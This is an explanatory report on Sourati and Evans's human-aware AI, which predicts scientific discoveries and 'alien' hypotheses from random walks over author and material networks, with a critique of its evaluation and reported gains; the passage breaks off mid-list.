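# James Evans and Jamshid Sourati on human-aware AI for scientific discovery

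## What is human-aware AI, and how does it represent scientists?

Human-aware AI predicts scientific discoveries from the research literature, taking account of the scientists as well as their findings. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Jamshid Sourati and James Evans (2023) gave this name to a model that uses the authorship of past papers to estimate which hypotheses a research community will reach next. They also reversed the approach to propose what they call "alien" hypotheses, which look scientifically plausible but which scientists are unlikely to think of soon. A hypothesis here pairs a material or drug with a property, as in "this compound is thermoelectric" or "vancomycin treats pneumonia". A discovery is the first published report of such a pairing.

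Evans and Sourati both worked in the University of Chicago's sociology department when the paper appeared. Evans directs the university's Knowledge Lab, which studies how groups of people and machines come to know things. Noema's author page *James Evans* also lists him as a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute and Google. Sourati, a machine-learning specialist who had earlier worked on medical images, is now an assistant professor of computing at DePaul University, according to its page *Jamshid Sourati*.

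The project's first preprint, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (April 2021), covered both predicting what scientists will find and deliberately avoiding those predictions. Sourati and Evans then posted the second part separately as *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (July 2022). A June 2023 preprint recombined the two parts, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* the following month.

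All these versions address the problem of having far more candidates than anyone can test. Sourati and Evans worked with a pool of about 100,000 inorganic compounds, any of which might have a useful electrical property. Pairing some 4,000 approved drugs with 100 diseases gives another 400,000 candidates. Researchers had already trained models on published findings to pick the candidates most worth testing, but those models typically used what the papers said and not who wrote them. Sourati and Evans argue that this throws away useful information, because what scientists study next depends heavily on what they have studied before and whom they know.

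### Two precedents

Don Swanson, an information scientist who also worked at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that two bodies of literature can together imply a hypothesis that nobody has noticed. Raynaud's disorder makes the blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. One set of papers linked the disorder to thick blood, and another reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. Together they suggest that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, but apparently nobody had made the connection. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on similar blood changes and Raynaud's, and found no references or other bibliographic clues connecting the two groups. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* dates the field of literature-based discovery from this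 example.

A clinical trial soon followed. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, Digiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) gave fish oil or olive oil to 32 patients and then chilled their hands. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease, chilling no longer set off an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson (1989) treated an early report of the trial as support for his method. That seems fair, although the trial was small and only some of the patients benefited.

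Swanson's own evidence concerned citations. Sourati and Evans focus on people instead, and argue that neither field was likely to link fish oil to Raynaud's because no scientist knew both literatures and could infer the connection. Swanson found a single gap of this kind by hand, and they want to measure how wide such gaps are.

The second precedent supplied the method. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, collected about 3.3 million scientific abstracts, kept the 1.5 million that concerned inorganic materials, and trained a small neural network called Word2Vec on them. Word2Vec learns to predict which words are likely to appear near a given word. In the process it assigns every word an embedding, here a list of 200 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists.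 Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in a 200-dimensional space and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Although the program had been given no chemical knowledge, the five compounds it placed closest to LiCoO₂, a common battery cathode, were all lithium-ion cathode materials too. Because chemical formulas and ordinary words share one space, the team could also rank compounds by their closeness to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a temperature difference into a voltage. Some high-ranking compounds had never appeared in an abstract with that word or related terms, and the team treated these as predictions.

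Tshitoyan and colleagues tested the model's predictions by retraining it on abstracts from before a series of cut-off years and checking its top 50 candidates against later papers. On average, these candidates were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within five years. One candidate, CuGaTe₂, ranked in the top five when the model used only abstracts from before 2009, about four years before researchers reported it as a good thermoelectric.

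Sourati and Evans replicated this method exactly and used it as their comparison, the content-only model, which has no information about authors. The model can use abstracts to place a compound near "band gap" or "photovoltaic", but it can't detect, for example, that the only three people who understand the compound have just begun to collaborate with a thermoelectrics group.

### From individual minds to communities

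The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic in 1973. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which misleads them when memorable things are rare. Sourati and Evans extend the idea from individuals to communities. The more scientists work on a combination of topics, the more often their colleagues hear about it at conferences and read about it in journals. The combination becomes easy to imagine, so more people investigate it. In this report, cognitive availability means how readily a community could think of a hypothesis, given what its members have studied and whom they know.

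This stretches the original concept a good deal. Tversky and Kahneman wrote about judgments of frequency, while Sourati and Evans are concerned with which ideas occur to people. But the model doesn't require the psychology to be the same, only that experience and acquaintance shape what scientists try next and that publication records capture enough of both to be useful.

Sourati and Evans illustrate the claim with ferroelectricity, a reversible electric polarization useful in sensors. Suppose a scientist who studies ferroelectricity once worked with lead titanate. She is more likely to wonder whether that compound is ferroelectric than someone who has never worked with it. If she later writes a paper with someone who has worked with sodium nitrite, their conversations may well lead her to wonder about sodium nitrite too. Both compounds are ferroelectric.

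### The hypergraph and the random walks

The model stores these relations in a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of points instead of only two. Each paper is a link, and the points it joins (the "nodes") are its authors and the materials and properties named in its title or abstract. The hypergraph leaves out all other words. Blood viscosity, which was central to Swanson's argument, would not appear in the medical hypergraph because it is neither a drug nor a disease.

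Sourati and Evans took the inorganic materials papers from the same 1.5 million that Tshitoyan and colleagues had used, and the medical papers from the MEDLINE database, which provided 27.5 million usable records. Both sets needed reliable author identities, because treating two people with the same name as one person can create a false link between their fields. For MEDLINE, they used an existing set of author identifications with a precision of about 98.6% and a recall of about 97.6%.

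From this material the model produces a ranking as follows.

1. Choose a prediction year and build the hypergraph from the five years before it. For 2001, that means papers from 1996 to 2000. Older collaborations, the authors reason, no longer shape what people think of.
2. Start at the property of interest, say ferroelectricity, and pick at random a paper that mentions it.
3. Pick at random an author or a material in that paper, and move there.
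4. Pick at random another paper containing that author or material, pick a node in it, and continue in this way for up to 20 steps, stopping early at a dead end.
5. Repeat the whole walk 250,000 times.
6. Delete the authors from every sequence, leaving only materials and properties.
7. Train Word2Vec on the shortened sequences as if each were a sentence, which yields a 200-number embedding for every material and property.
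8. Rank the materials by cosine similarity to the property. The top 50 are the predictions.

In a walk, a step from one author to another represents a conversation between collaborators. A step between an author and a material represents that person's experience of working with it. A step between two materials, or between a property and a material, represents a connection that someone could make by reading. These interpretations may not always hold, since two people who co-wrote a paper with fifty authors may never have spoken. Co-authorship is the only social tie in the model, though Sourati and Evans acknowledge that one could add others, such as working in the same institution or attending the same conference.

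The sixth step deletes the authors from each random walk, but by then they have helped determine which terms appear near each other. For example, a walk might run from ferroelectricity to author A, then to lead titanate, author B, author C and finally sodium nitrite. Without the authors, it reads "ferroelectricity, lead titanate, sodium nitrite". Ferroelectricity and sodium nitrite now appear in the same sentence because a chain of people connects them, even if no paper has ever mentioned both. Word2Vec treats items within eight places of each other as context, so materials that many such chains connect to ferroelectricity tend to get embeddings close to it. The technique of training a word model on random walks is called DeepWalk, and it predates this work by almost a decade.

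Walks rarely cross between two literatures that share no scientists, though they can do so through a material that both mention.

### How much weight to give to people

Authors make up 94% of the author and material nodes in the inorganic materials data and more than 99.95% in the medical data. If every node in a paper had the same chance of selection, the walks would consist mostly of authors and seldom reach a compound or drug.

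Sourati and Evans correct for this with a setting called alpha (α), the ratio between the chance of picking a material and the chance of picking an author. When a paper contains both,

Pr(material) = α / (α + 1)  and  Pr(author) = 1 / (α + 1).

If a paper has nine authors and one material, uniform sampling picks the material 10% of the time. With α = 1, the walk goes to the material half the time and to each author about 5.6% of the time. Raising α to 10 increases the material's probability to about 91%, and lowering α to 0.5 reduces it to a third.

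The choice of α reflects an assumption about how discoveries come about. A higher α represents researchers who find ideas more by reading and less by talking to colleagues. At α = 0, the walk visits only authors. In the limit α → ∞, it visits only materials and ends when it lands on a paper that has none.

### A direct calculation

The embedding is the authors' main measure of how close a material is to a property, but they also use a simpler one that needs no simulated walks and no neural network. It is the probability that a walk starting at the property P reaches the material M in exactly two steps, by way of an author:

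Pr(P → author → M) = Σₐ Pr(a | P) × Pr(M | a)

The sum runs over all authors a. With uniform sampling, the first factor is

Pr(a | P) = (1 / d(P)) × Σₑ 1 / d(e)

where d(P) is the number of papers that mention the property, the sum covers every paper e that contains both the property and the author, and d(e) is the number of nodes in that paper. The first part is the chance of choosing a particular paper, and the second the chance of choosing the author within it. Pr(M | a) has the same form, with the author as the starting point and the material as the destination.

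Suppose the property appears in 2 papers, and an author wrote one of them, which has 5 nodes. The first step then has probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1. If the author has 4 papers, and the only one that mentions the material has 4 nodes, the second step has probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625. The route through this author has probability 0.1 × 0.0625 = 0.00625. The material's score is the total over all such authors, and it is used only to rank materials against each other. If three of the author's papers mentioned the material, with 4 nodes each, the route would be three times as likely, at 0.01875. The measure therefore gives higher scores to materials that the property's researchers specialize in than to ones they mentioned only once.

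A three-step version passes through two authors in a row to account for scientists who learn of a material from a co-author. Sourati and Evans stop at three steps because the computation grows quickly with each added step. Both versions are more local than the embedding, whose walks can follow much longer chains.

To check the approach, Sourati and Evans took 5,000 random papers from each of two journals, *Nature Medicine* and *Applied Optics*, and calculated how closely the papers' authors were connected to the term "coronavirus". About 92% of the *Nature Medicine* authors had a connection of one or two steps, compared with 51% of the *Applied Optics* authors. Among the connected authors, the average strength was almost five times as high for *Nature Medicine*. Any sensible index of subjects would probably give a similar result, so the check rules out little more than gross errors.

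Sourati and Evans stress that their human-aware model works with less data than the content-only model, since it gains the bylines but loses nearly all the text. Because the models differ in both ways, the human-aware one could score better because the bylines improve its predictions or simply because it discards distracting words. The α → ∞ setting helps to separate these explanations, because it discards the same words but also ignores the authors.

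## How well did it predict discoveries and the people who made them?

Sourati and Evans tested their model much as Tshitoyan and colleagues had tested theirs. They took its top 50 predictions for each property and measured precision, the share that scientists linked to the property after the prediction year. They ran the same test on the content-only model and on a random selection.

### Materials and drugs

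The first experiment covered three properties of inorganic compounds: thermoelectricity, ferroelectricity and photovoltaic capacity, which is the ability to turn light into electricity. The prediction year was 2001, and the model chose from about 100,000 compounds found in the 1.5 million materials papers. Sourati and Evans compared its choices with papers published up to the end of 2018. Averaged over the three properties, the human-aware model was about twice as precise as the content-only model.

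The human-aware model stayed clearly ahead of the content-only one when Sourati and Evans repeated the experiment with lists of 25 and 100 compounds, and with hypergraphs covering two and ten years of papers instead of five. Shorter lists were generally more precise, and five years worked slightly better than two or ten.

For medicine, Sourati and Evans had both models predict which of about 4,000 approved drugs researchers would link to each of 100 diseases after 2001. They took the correct answers from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, whose expert curators record how chemicals affect human health. The human-aware model's precision was 43% higher than the content-only model's in relative terms, so if the content-only model found 10 correct drugs, the human-aware model would find about 14. The 100 diseases were the ones with the most recorded links to drugs in the pool. This makes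 correct guesses easier, so it probably raised both models' precision without favoring either.

### COVID-19 and the "400%"

For COVID-19, the prediction year was 2020, so the model used papers from 2015 to 2019 and looked for drugs close to the term "coronavirus". A prediction counted as correct if the drug then appeared in a COVID-related study on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials. By the end of 2020, 38% of the embedding's predictions were correct, compared with 36% of those from the direct calculation of short routes through authors and 10% of the content-only model's. By the end of July 2021, the figures were 42% for the human-aware model and 12% for the content-only one. The human-aware predictions also beat a forecast that Deisy Morselli Gysi and colleagues had made from protein interactions, which the human-aware model had no information about.

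Sourati and Evans describe these precisions as 350 to 400% higher than the content-only model's, and their abstract gives the improvement as "up to 400%". Their own figures give smaller increases, since 38% is 280% higher than 10% and 42% is 250% higher than 12%. They apparently reported the ratios, 3.8 and 3.5, as if they were the increases. A University of Chicago press release, *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows*, drops the "up to" and credits the model with a 400% improvement in general, though the gains for materials and for other diseases were far smaller.

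The ratio is also large because the content-only model did badly. By early August 2021, 279 of the roughly 4,000 drugs in the pool had entered a COVID-19 study, or about 7%, so 50 drugs picked at random would include three or four correct ones on average. The content-only model found six, and a random selection would do at least that well about one time in seven. The human-aware model found 21, six times as many as expected by chance. That is a strong result, and the comparison with chance describes it better than the ratio between the models, because the content-only model's six correct predictions may have been due to chance.

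The two models shared only two correct predictions. The human-aware model made 19 others, and the content-only model made four. By Sourati and Evans's counts, each of the 19 drugs had at least 1,585 mentions in the earlier literature, while none of the four had more than 398. They conclude that their model works better for frequently mentioned candidates. But doctors looking for a treatment in an emergency are likely to try drugs they already know, so a list of the most-mentioned drugs might also have scored well. Sourati and Evans don't report that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the network of scientists and how much from the drugs' popularity.

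Progesterone, a female sex hormone, is their best evidence that the model does more than count mentions. Before the pandemic, very few papers connected it with coronaviruses. The human-aware model ranked it 44th and the content-only model 2,334th. Many of the random walks reached it by moving from papers on virology and immunology to studies of how diseases affect men and women differently, and then to work on the female reproductive system. Two trials of progesterone followed, one in 2020 and one in 2021. The trial researchers chose it because fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19, and because progesterone reduces inflammation and might calm an overactive immune response in men.

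The walks thus passed through much the same topics as the researchers' own reasoning. Sourati and Evans add that the model had picked out 75% of the papers from 2015 to 2019 that one of the trials cited, and that 60% of the scientists who wrote them appeared in its walks. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many papers the model picks out from the reference list of an unrelated trial, because 250,000 walks of up to 20 steps each can reach many papers. Progesterone is also a single case, which Sourati and Evans chose after seeing the results.

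### What author information adds

Part of the gain doesn't depend on knowing who the scientists are, since walks that skip authors altogether (α → ∞) still beat the content-only model substantially. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in titles and abstracts distort Word2Vec's predictions, while the materials named in a paper are more specific clues to what its readers will try next.

Walks through authors alone (α = 0) did so much worse that Sourati and Evans left them out of the main results. An even balance between authors and materials (α = 1) gave the highest and most consistent precision. Moving the balance toward materials (α = 10) did little harm, but moving it toward authors (α = 0.5) lowered precision markedly, and for photovoltaics the model no longer beat the content-only one. Sourati and Evans infer that reading too much and networking too little harms scientists less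 than the reverse. That inference takes the simulation rather literally, since an author in this hypergraph is often just a long list of papers, and a walk that visits only authors never reaches a compound.

Sourati and Evans made a cleaner comparison with a second method, a graph neural network called GraphSAGE, which computes an item's embedding by combining information from its neighbors in a network. They trained it once with authors and once without. In the version without authors, two materials are neighbors only if the same paper mentions both. In the full version, they are also neighbors if the same person has worked on both.

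| Property | Precision with authors | Precision without authors | Extra correct predictions out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermoelectricity | 62% | 48% | 7 |
| Ferroelectricity | 58% | 50% | 4 |
| Photovoltaic capacity | 74% | 58% | 8 |

Author information raised precision by 16% to 29% in relative terms. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than the doubling over the content-only model. It may somewhat understate the value of author information, because the network started from the content-only model's word embeddings, and Sourati and Evans think this kept its predictions close to that model's.

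Even if including authors clearly improved the model's predictions, that would not show why. Sourati and Evans argue that experience and conversation determine which ideas occur to people. But chemists also tend to work on families of related compounds, so a shared author may only indicate that two materials are chemically similar. Either could explain higher precision. Which one is right doesn't matter for forecasting, but it does matter for the claim that the model represents what a community can think of.

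Their explanation also implies that author information should help most where there is little to read. A scientist can find promising candidates by reading a sample of papers or a review article when thousands of papers discuss a property, but when only a few do, she depends more on what she and her colleagues have worked on. Sourati and Evans found that adding authors to the walks improved precision more for properties that took up a smaller share of the literature. For photovoltaics, walks without authors were already competitive. The neural network doesn't fit this pattern, because adding authors helped it most for photovoltaics.

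The model's precision for diseases was higher when earlier papers mentioned the relevant drugs often. The correlation was strong, at 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. This need not conflict with the previous point, because it concerns how much scientists had written about the drugs rather than the disease. It also concerns overall precision rather than the improvement from adding authors. Coronaviruses, for example, were a fairly small field before 2020, while progesterone appeared in thousands of papers. In such a case, little has been written about the disease, but many people have experience with the drug, and some of them have links to the people who study the disease.

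More recent work with language models has found a smaller benefit. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for scientific forecasting that Evans co-authored, asked GPT-5 to write the title and abstract of a real future paper on AI, given the most important papers it would cite. GPT-5 also rated the result's similarity to the real title and abstract from 1 to 10. Adding the authors' earlier papers to the prompt raised the average score only from 5.64 to 5.72. A randomly chosen cited paper, submitted as the answer, scored 4.31, and a paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10.

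This doesn't refute the earlier result. The cited papers already show much of what the team knows, so its publication history has less to add. AI research is also a crowded field with a large literature, where Sourati and Evans would expect author information to matter least. But the later result suggests that their gains may not carry over to modern systems that can use the full text.

### Time to discovery, and the discoverers

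If familiarity drives discovery, scientists should get sooner to the compounds that more of a property's researchers already know. To test this, Sourati and Evans defined the expert density of a property P and a material M as

density(P, M) = (authors who have published on both) / (authors who have published on either).

If 100 authors have written about the property and 50 about the material, with 10 people in both groups, the density is 10/140, or about 0.07. Among pairings that scientists eventually reported, those with higher density tended to be discovered earlier. The correlation was strong for the three energy-related properties and for COVID-19. Of the 100 other diseases, 67 had a statistically significant correlation, all but one in the expected direction. These correlations averaged only −0.18, so expert density accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in the order of discovery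 and is little help in predicting when a particular drug will be discovered.

The same hypergraph can rank people. Sourati and Evans calculated the probability that a walk from a property reaches a given author through one material, and took the 50 highest-scoring authors as the predicted discoverers. They repeated this for every prediction year from 2001 to 2017. On average, 40% of the 50 published a newly discovered thermoelectric or ferroelectric material in the following year, and 20% did so for photovoltaics. Everyone listed on a paper with at least one discovery counted as a discoverer.

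For each property, the experiment produced a list of people likely to report some new material with that property, without identifying the material. Its precision reached 40% for only two of the three properties. The University of Chicago press release overstates this result when it describes the model as predicting, with over 40% precision, the people who would make "each of those discoveries". Many of the people listed may simply have led groups that report new compounds every year. As with the drugs, a comparison with the field's most prolific authors would help, but the paper doesn't include one.

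A separate analysis came closer to what the press release described. Sourati and Evans took materials that the model had correctly predicted and ranked scientists by how close they were to both the material and the property. The actual discoverers ranked well above where random selection would have placed them. But the analysis left out any discovery whose authors had never appeared in the random walks, so it excluded some of the hardest cases.

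Simple counts can be hard to beat in predictions about people. Ajith and colleagues gave several systems the first author of a future paper and asked them to name the co-authors. They scored the answers by R-precision, which for a paper with four co-authors to find is the share of the system's top four names that are right. Ranking people by how often they had already written with the first author scored 0.28, while the best standard embedding method scored 0.18. The best system, an automated agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing ranking strategies, reached only 0.34. In its account of the project, the University of Chicago lists first-time collaborations among the things that remain hard to predict. These collaborations connect separate groups of scientists, so they are especially important to Sourati and Evans's theory.

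### What counted as a discovery

All these precisions depend on what counts as a discovery. For the energy-related properties, Sourati and Evans followed the earlier study they replicated and counted a compound as discovered when it first appeared together with one of the property's keywords. A paper reporting that a compound is a poor thermoelectric could therefore count as the discovery that it is thermoelectric. The disease experiment has the advantage of a database curated by experts, but the database covers harmful effects as well as treatments, and the paper doesn't mention removing the harmful ones.

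For COVID-19, a predicted drug counted as correct if it entered a registered study, whatever the result. Sourati and Evans took this rule from Morselli Gysi and colleagues, reasoning that a drug needs some evidence behind it before anyone pays for a trial. The correct predictions that only the human-aware model made included oxygen, calcium, ethanol, iron, silver and zinc. Several of these are routine in hospitals, so their appearance in a trial's design is unsurprising. Others were more specific, such as the leukemia drug imatinib and the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir. Only the content-only model correctly predicted three antivirals and the antiparasitic drug nitazoxanide. Nitazoxanide went into more than 20 registered studies and silver went into one, but both count equally toward precision.

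The experiments therefore show that the model can predict which ideas scientists will study. They don't show that it can predict whether those ideas are right. This fits the theory behind the model, since cognitive availability is about which ideas people will have. But "discovery" is a generous word for a correct prediction, because the model's precision goes up when researchers rush to test a familiar drug, even if the drug turns out to be useless.

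## How does it produce "alien" hypotheses, and are they promising?

A forecast of what scientists will study next also suggests which ideas they will miss. To look for promising ones among those, Sourati and Evans score every pairing of a material and a property on how unfamiliar it is to scientists and how plausible it looks. A setting called beta (β) determines how much each score counts.

### Two scores and one setting

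The unfamiliarity score, s₁, is based on the number of steps in the shortest path from the property to the material in the hypergraph. Longer paths mean less familiar pairings.

The plausibility score, s₂, is based on the content-only model's cosine similarity between the material and the property. A compound scores high on both measures when abstracts describe it in much the same terms as known thermoelectrics, but nobody close to the thermoelectrics community has worked with it.

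The shortest path is a cruder measure of familiarity than the random walks, because two topics that share a single scientist are as close as two that share hundreds. Sourati and Evans point out that scientists can easily connect topics many steps apart if enough people work on the topics in between, which counting steps doesn't capture. Path length also becomes uninformative in fields where people work on many topics. Nearly every pair of ideas in machine learning lies within two steps, so *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) replaced path length with a learned measure.

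Adding the raw scores together would not work. Path lengths are whole numbers with no upper limit, and two items with no path between them are infinitely far apart. Cosine similarities vary continuously and roughly follow a bell curve. Sourati and Evans therefore rank the candidates on each measure and convert each rank to the value at the same position in a normal distribution. With 99 candidates, the 50th from the bottom gets 0, the 84th about 1 and the 98th about 2. After a further rescaling, both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then combine as follows, where |β| is β without its sign:

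final score = β × s₁ + (1 − |β|) × s₂

At β = 0, only plausibility counts, so the method is identical to the content-only model. Positive values favor unfamiliar pairings, and negative values favor familiar ones. Plausibility and familiarity have equal weight at 0.5 and −0.5, and plausibility has no weight at 1 and −1.

Suppose that three compounds have the following scores.

| Compound | s₁ | s₂ | Final score, β = 0 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.9 |
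|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| C | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

B's score at β = 0.3, for instance, is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.13. Compound A, which is plausible and familiar, scores highest at β = 0. B scores highest at β = 0.3 because it is only a little less plausible than A but much less familiar. C scores highest at β = 0.9. It is even less familiar to scientists, but the literature gives little reason to believe in it. A good alien hypothesis is like B, so β has to be high enough for B to outscore A and low enough for B to outscore C.

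### Would scientists have missed them?

Sourati and Evans generated 50 hypotheses at each of several β values for the three energy-related properties, COVID-19 and 400 other diseases. The prediction year was again 2020 for COVID-19 and 2001 for everything else. Scientists later published fewer of the hypotheses generated at higher β values. Those they published tended to take longer to appear, for the energy-related properties and for 70% of the 400 diseases. For COVID-19, none of the drugs chosen with β above 0.4 had entered a registered study by the end of July 2021.

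So distance in the hypergraph tracks what scientists overlook, as the forecasting results suggested. The waiting times are less reliable at high β, where few hypotheses were ever published and each average is based on few discoveries.

It is also unclear why scientists overlooked these pairings. A compound that appears in a single obscure paper is probably many steps from almost everything, so a method that favors distance may pick compounds that hardly anyone studies as well as ones that could connect two active fields. Scientists would be slow to reach either kind, but Swanson's fish oil was of the second kind, with a literature of its own.

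### Judging merit without experiments

Publication records can't show whether an unpublished hypothesis is any good. Sourati and Evans treat the quality of such hypotheses partly as a question about how efficiently science works. If scientists always pursued the best ideas, hypotheses should get worse the farther they are from what most scientists study. But if scientists cluster around the same topics and use up the good ideas there, hypotheses might get better with distance, up to a point.

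To find out, they used theoretical scores, which estimate a hypothesis's merit without an experiment. For thermoelectricity, the score is the power factor, which combines the voltage a material produces from a temperature difference with how well it conducts electricity. Other researchers had already calculated it from quantum mechanics for many compounds. The power factor leaves out heat conduction, although a good thermoelectric must conduct heat poorly. Of about 12,600 compounds mentioned in papers from 1996 to 2000, only about 3,500 had a calculated power factor.

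For ferroelectricity, the score is the calculated strength of a compound's electric polarization. The scores came from a computer-generated list of likely ferroelectrics with 167 distinct chemical formulas, but Sourati and Evans considered 2,551 candidates. Any candidate missing from the list scored zero. A good ferroelectric that the list's compilers had overlooked would therefore count as a bad prediction, even though the method is supposed to find such compounds.

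For diseases, the score comes from the network of protein interactions that Morselli Gysi and colleagues used for COVID-19. It measures how close a drug's target proteins are to the proteins involved in the disease. A high score suggests the drug will affect the disease, though not necessarily for the better. For the 2001 predictions, the scores covered 1,179 drugs.

Sourati and Evans had theoretical scores for 178 of their 404 properties, and none for photovoltaics. They regard the scores as a conservative test because scientists built them from accepted theory and can already consult them when choosing what to study. An idea that accepted theory undervalues would get a low score.

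Sourati and Evans report that precision drops sharply as β passes from negative to positive, whereas the average theoretical score does not drop until about β = 0.4. This pattern appears for thermoelectricity, ferroelectricity and most of the diseases. They argue that β values between these two declines produce hypotheses that are both good and unlikely to occur to scientists.

### The expectation gap

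Sourati and Evans summarize the difference between the two declines in a number called the expectation gap, which they calculate for a given property in the following steps.

1. Measure precision at each β, and divide each result by the total so that they add up to 1.
2. Use these shares as weights to calculate an average β. This is the mean β of the "discoverable" predictions.
3. Do the same with the proportion of predictions that are plausible, meaning that their theoretical score is at least the average for materials scientists later reported. Predictions far from this threshold count for more than borderline ones.
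4. Subtract the discoverable mean from the plausible mean.

The gap was positive for nearly every property. Sourati and Evans take a positive gap to mean that raising β preserves the quality of predictions while making them less like those of scientists.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because an uninformative theoretical score would also produce a positive gap. Suppose precision is 30% at β = −0.5, 20% at 0 and 5% at 0.5. The weights are then 30/55, 20/55 and 5/55, so the discoverable mean is −0.5 × 30/55 + 0.5 × 5/55, or about −0.23. If the theoretical scores were random numbers, the proportion of plausible predictions would be about the same at every β, so the plausible mean would be about 0 and the gap about 0.23.

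The gap can be positive even when quality steadily worsens. If the plausible proportion in the same example fell from 60% to 50% and then 40%, the plausible mean would be about −0.07 and the gap about 0.16. A positive gap here requires only that precision fall faster than plausibility, and precision is bound to fall when the method deliberately avoids what scientists are likely to study.

To find the best value of β, Sourati and Evans calculated the probability that a prediction is both plausible and undiscovered. This probability was most consistently high at β between 0.2 and 0.3. The measure has a similar weakness, because it can rise even when undiscovered predictions become no more plausible. If 60% of them are plausible at every β, the probability rises from 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 when precision falls from 30% to 5%.

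### Does merit rise, or only fall more slowly?

The theoretical scores provide stronger evidence. In the cases that Sourati and Evans examined, the predictions' average score rose above the average for discoveries that scientists published, then dropped at high β. Random scores would not consistently show this pattern. One figure in the published paper is titled "Complementary AI predictions outperform human discoveries".

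The comparison is still fairly easy for the method to win, because it sets the method's 50 best candidates against all later discoveries, which for the energy-related properties can include compounds that researchers reported as poor. A list chosen at β = 0, with no attempt to avoid other scientists, might do as well. Sourati and Evans also emphasize that scores for thermoelectricity and alopecia (hair loss) rise strikingly from negative to positive β, which they attribute to scientists having exhausted the ideas closest to them. But the weight on plausibility rises from only 20% at β = −0.8 to 100% at β = 0, so scores could easily improve over that range even if scientists had not exhausted those ideas.

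A supplementary table from Sourati and Evans covers 176 diseases, and for most of them the average theoretical score is lower at β = 0.2 and β = 0.4 than at zero. At β = 0.2, the score is higher than at zero for 36 diseases, lower for 136 and the same for four. At β = 0.4, it is higher for 18 and lower for 158.

| Disease | Score, β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 | Later discovered, β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 |
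|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alopecia | 0.152 | 0.165 | 0.200 | 37% | 26% | 25% |
| Ascites | 0.142 | 0.176 | 0.245 | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| Adenocarcinoma | 0.066 | 0.009 | −0.133 | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| Average of all 176 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 15% | 14% | 10% |

The results for alopecia and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, are close to what Sourati and Evans hoped for. As β rises, the drugs look better and scientists find fewer of them. Adenocarcinoma, a common cancer, shows the opposite pattern. At β = 0.4, its drugs look much worse than at zero, and scientists later found slightly more of them. Several other tumors also have scores that drop below zero, perhaps because the drugs that act on a tumor's proteins are mostly cancer drugs, which oncologists already know.

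For most diseases, then, merit doesn't rise when the method avoids scientists. The weaker claim that merit falls more slowly than discoverability holds on average, but only narrowly. From β = 0 to β = 0.4, the average score falls by a little under a third and the share of later discoveries by a little over a third. This comparison is rough because a similarity score has no natural zero point. The sharp drop in precision that Sourati and Evans describe must therefore come mostly at negative β, where the method moves from imitating scientists to ignoring them.

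The averages also raise doubts about the recommended setting, a β between 0.2 and 0.3. For diseases, the predictions made at β = 0.2 are hardly more alien than those of the content-only model (β = 0). Scientists later found 14% of them, compared with 15% for the content-only model. For osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, they found 45% of the predictions made at β = 0.2. Sourati and Evans nevertheless describe hypotheses from the recommended range as "very unlikely to come from the scientific community".

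Any β above zero trades some plausibility for distance, so some loss of merit is expected. The method could still be useful if some of the ideas scientists overlook are about as good as their own. The ascites case suggests that such ideas exist, but the theoretical scores are too indirect to confirm it.

### Laboratory tests

A hypothesis may be missing from the literature because nobody thought of it, or because someone tried it, failed and never published the result. In *Are We Making AI Too Human?*, a June 2025 episode of the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, Evans argued that unpublished failures pile up where many scientists work, while few people work in the gaps between fields because they don't want to fail alone. He therefore expects plenty of easy discoveries in those gaps. His argument is a reasonable one for looking there, but only experiments can show whether he is right.

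Sourati and Evans did not test any alien hypotheses in a laboratory for their paper. In Axios' *AI is speeding up scientific discoveries and helping to spot new ideas* (2023), Evans said that the findings only matter if they deliver results, and that he was working with several labs to design experiments. Nearly two years later, he again said on Big Brains that he was working with labs on tests. No published result appears to have followed. Other AI-generated hypotheses have been tested in laboratories. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), for example, describes experiments on existing drugs that an AI system had proposed for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer.

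Laboratories may also be reluctant to fund ideas they find odd. Iyad Rahwan, who directs the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and later co-wrote *The Alien Space of Science*, told Axios that people may not use a machine's alien solution if they find it unintuitive, even when it works.

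## Should AI complement scientists instead of imitating them?

Sourati and Evans meant their alien hypotheses as a pilot for a larger claim, that AI should generate ideas scientists miss instead of copying how they think. The argument appears in their preprints and in Evans's later interviews.

1. Scientists crowd around past successes, because their careers reward it.
2. The crowd takes the best ideas first, so further work in the same place yields less.
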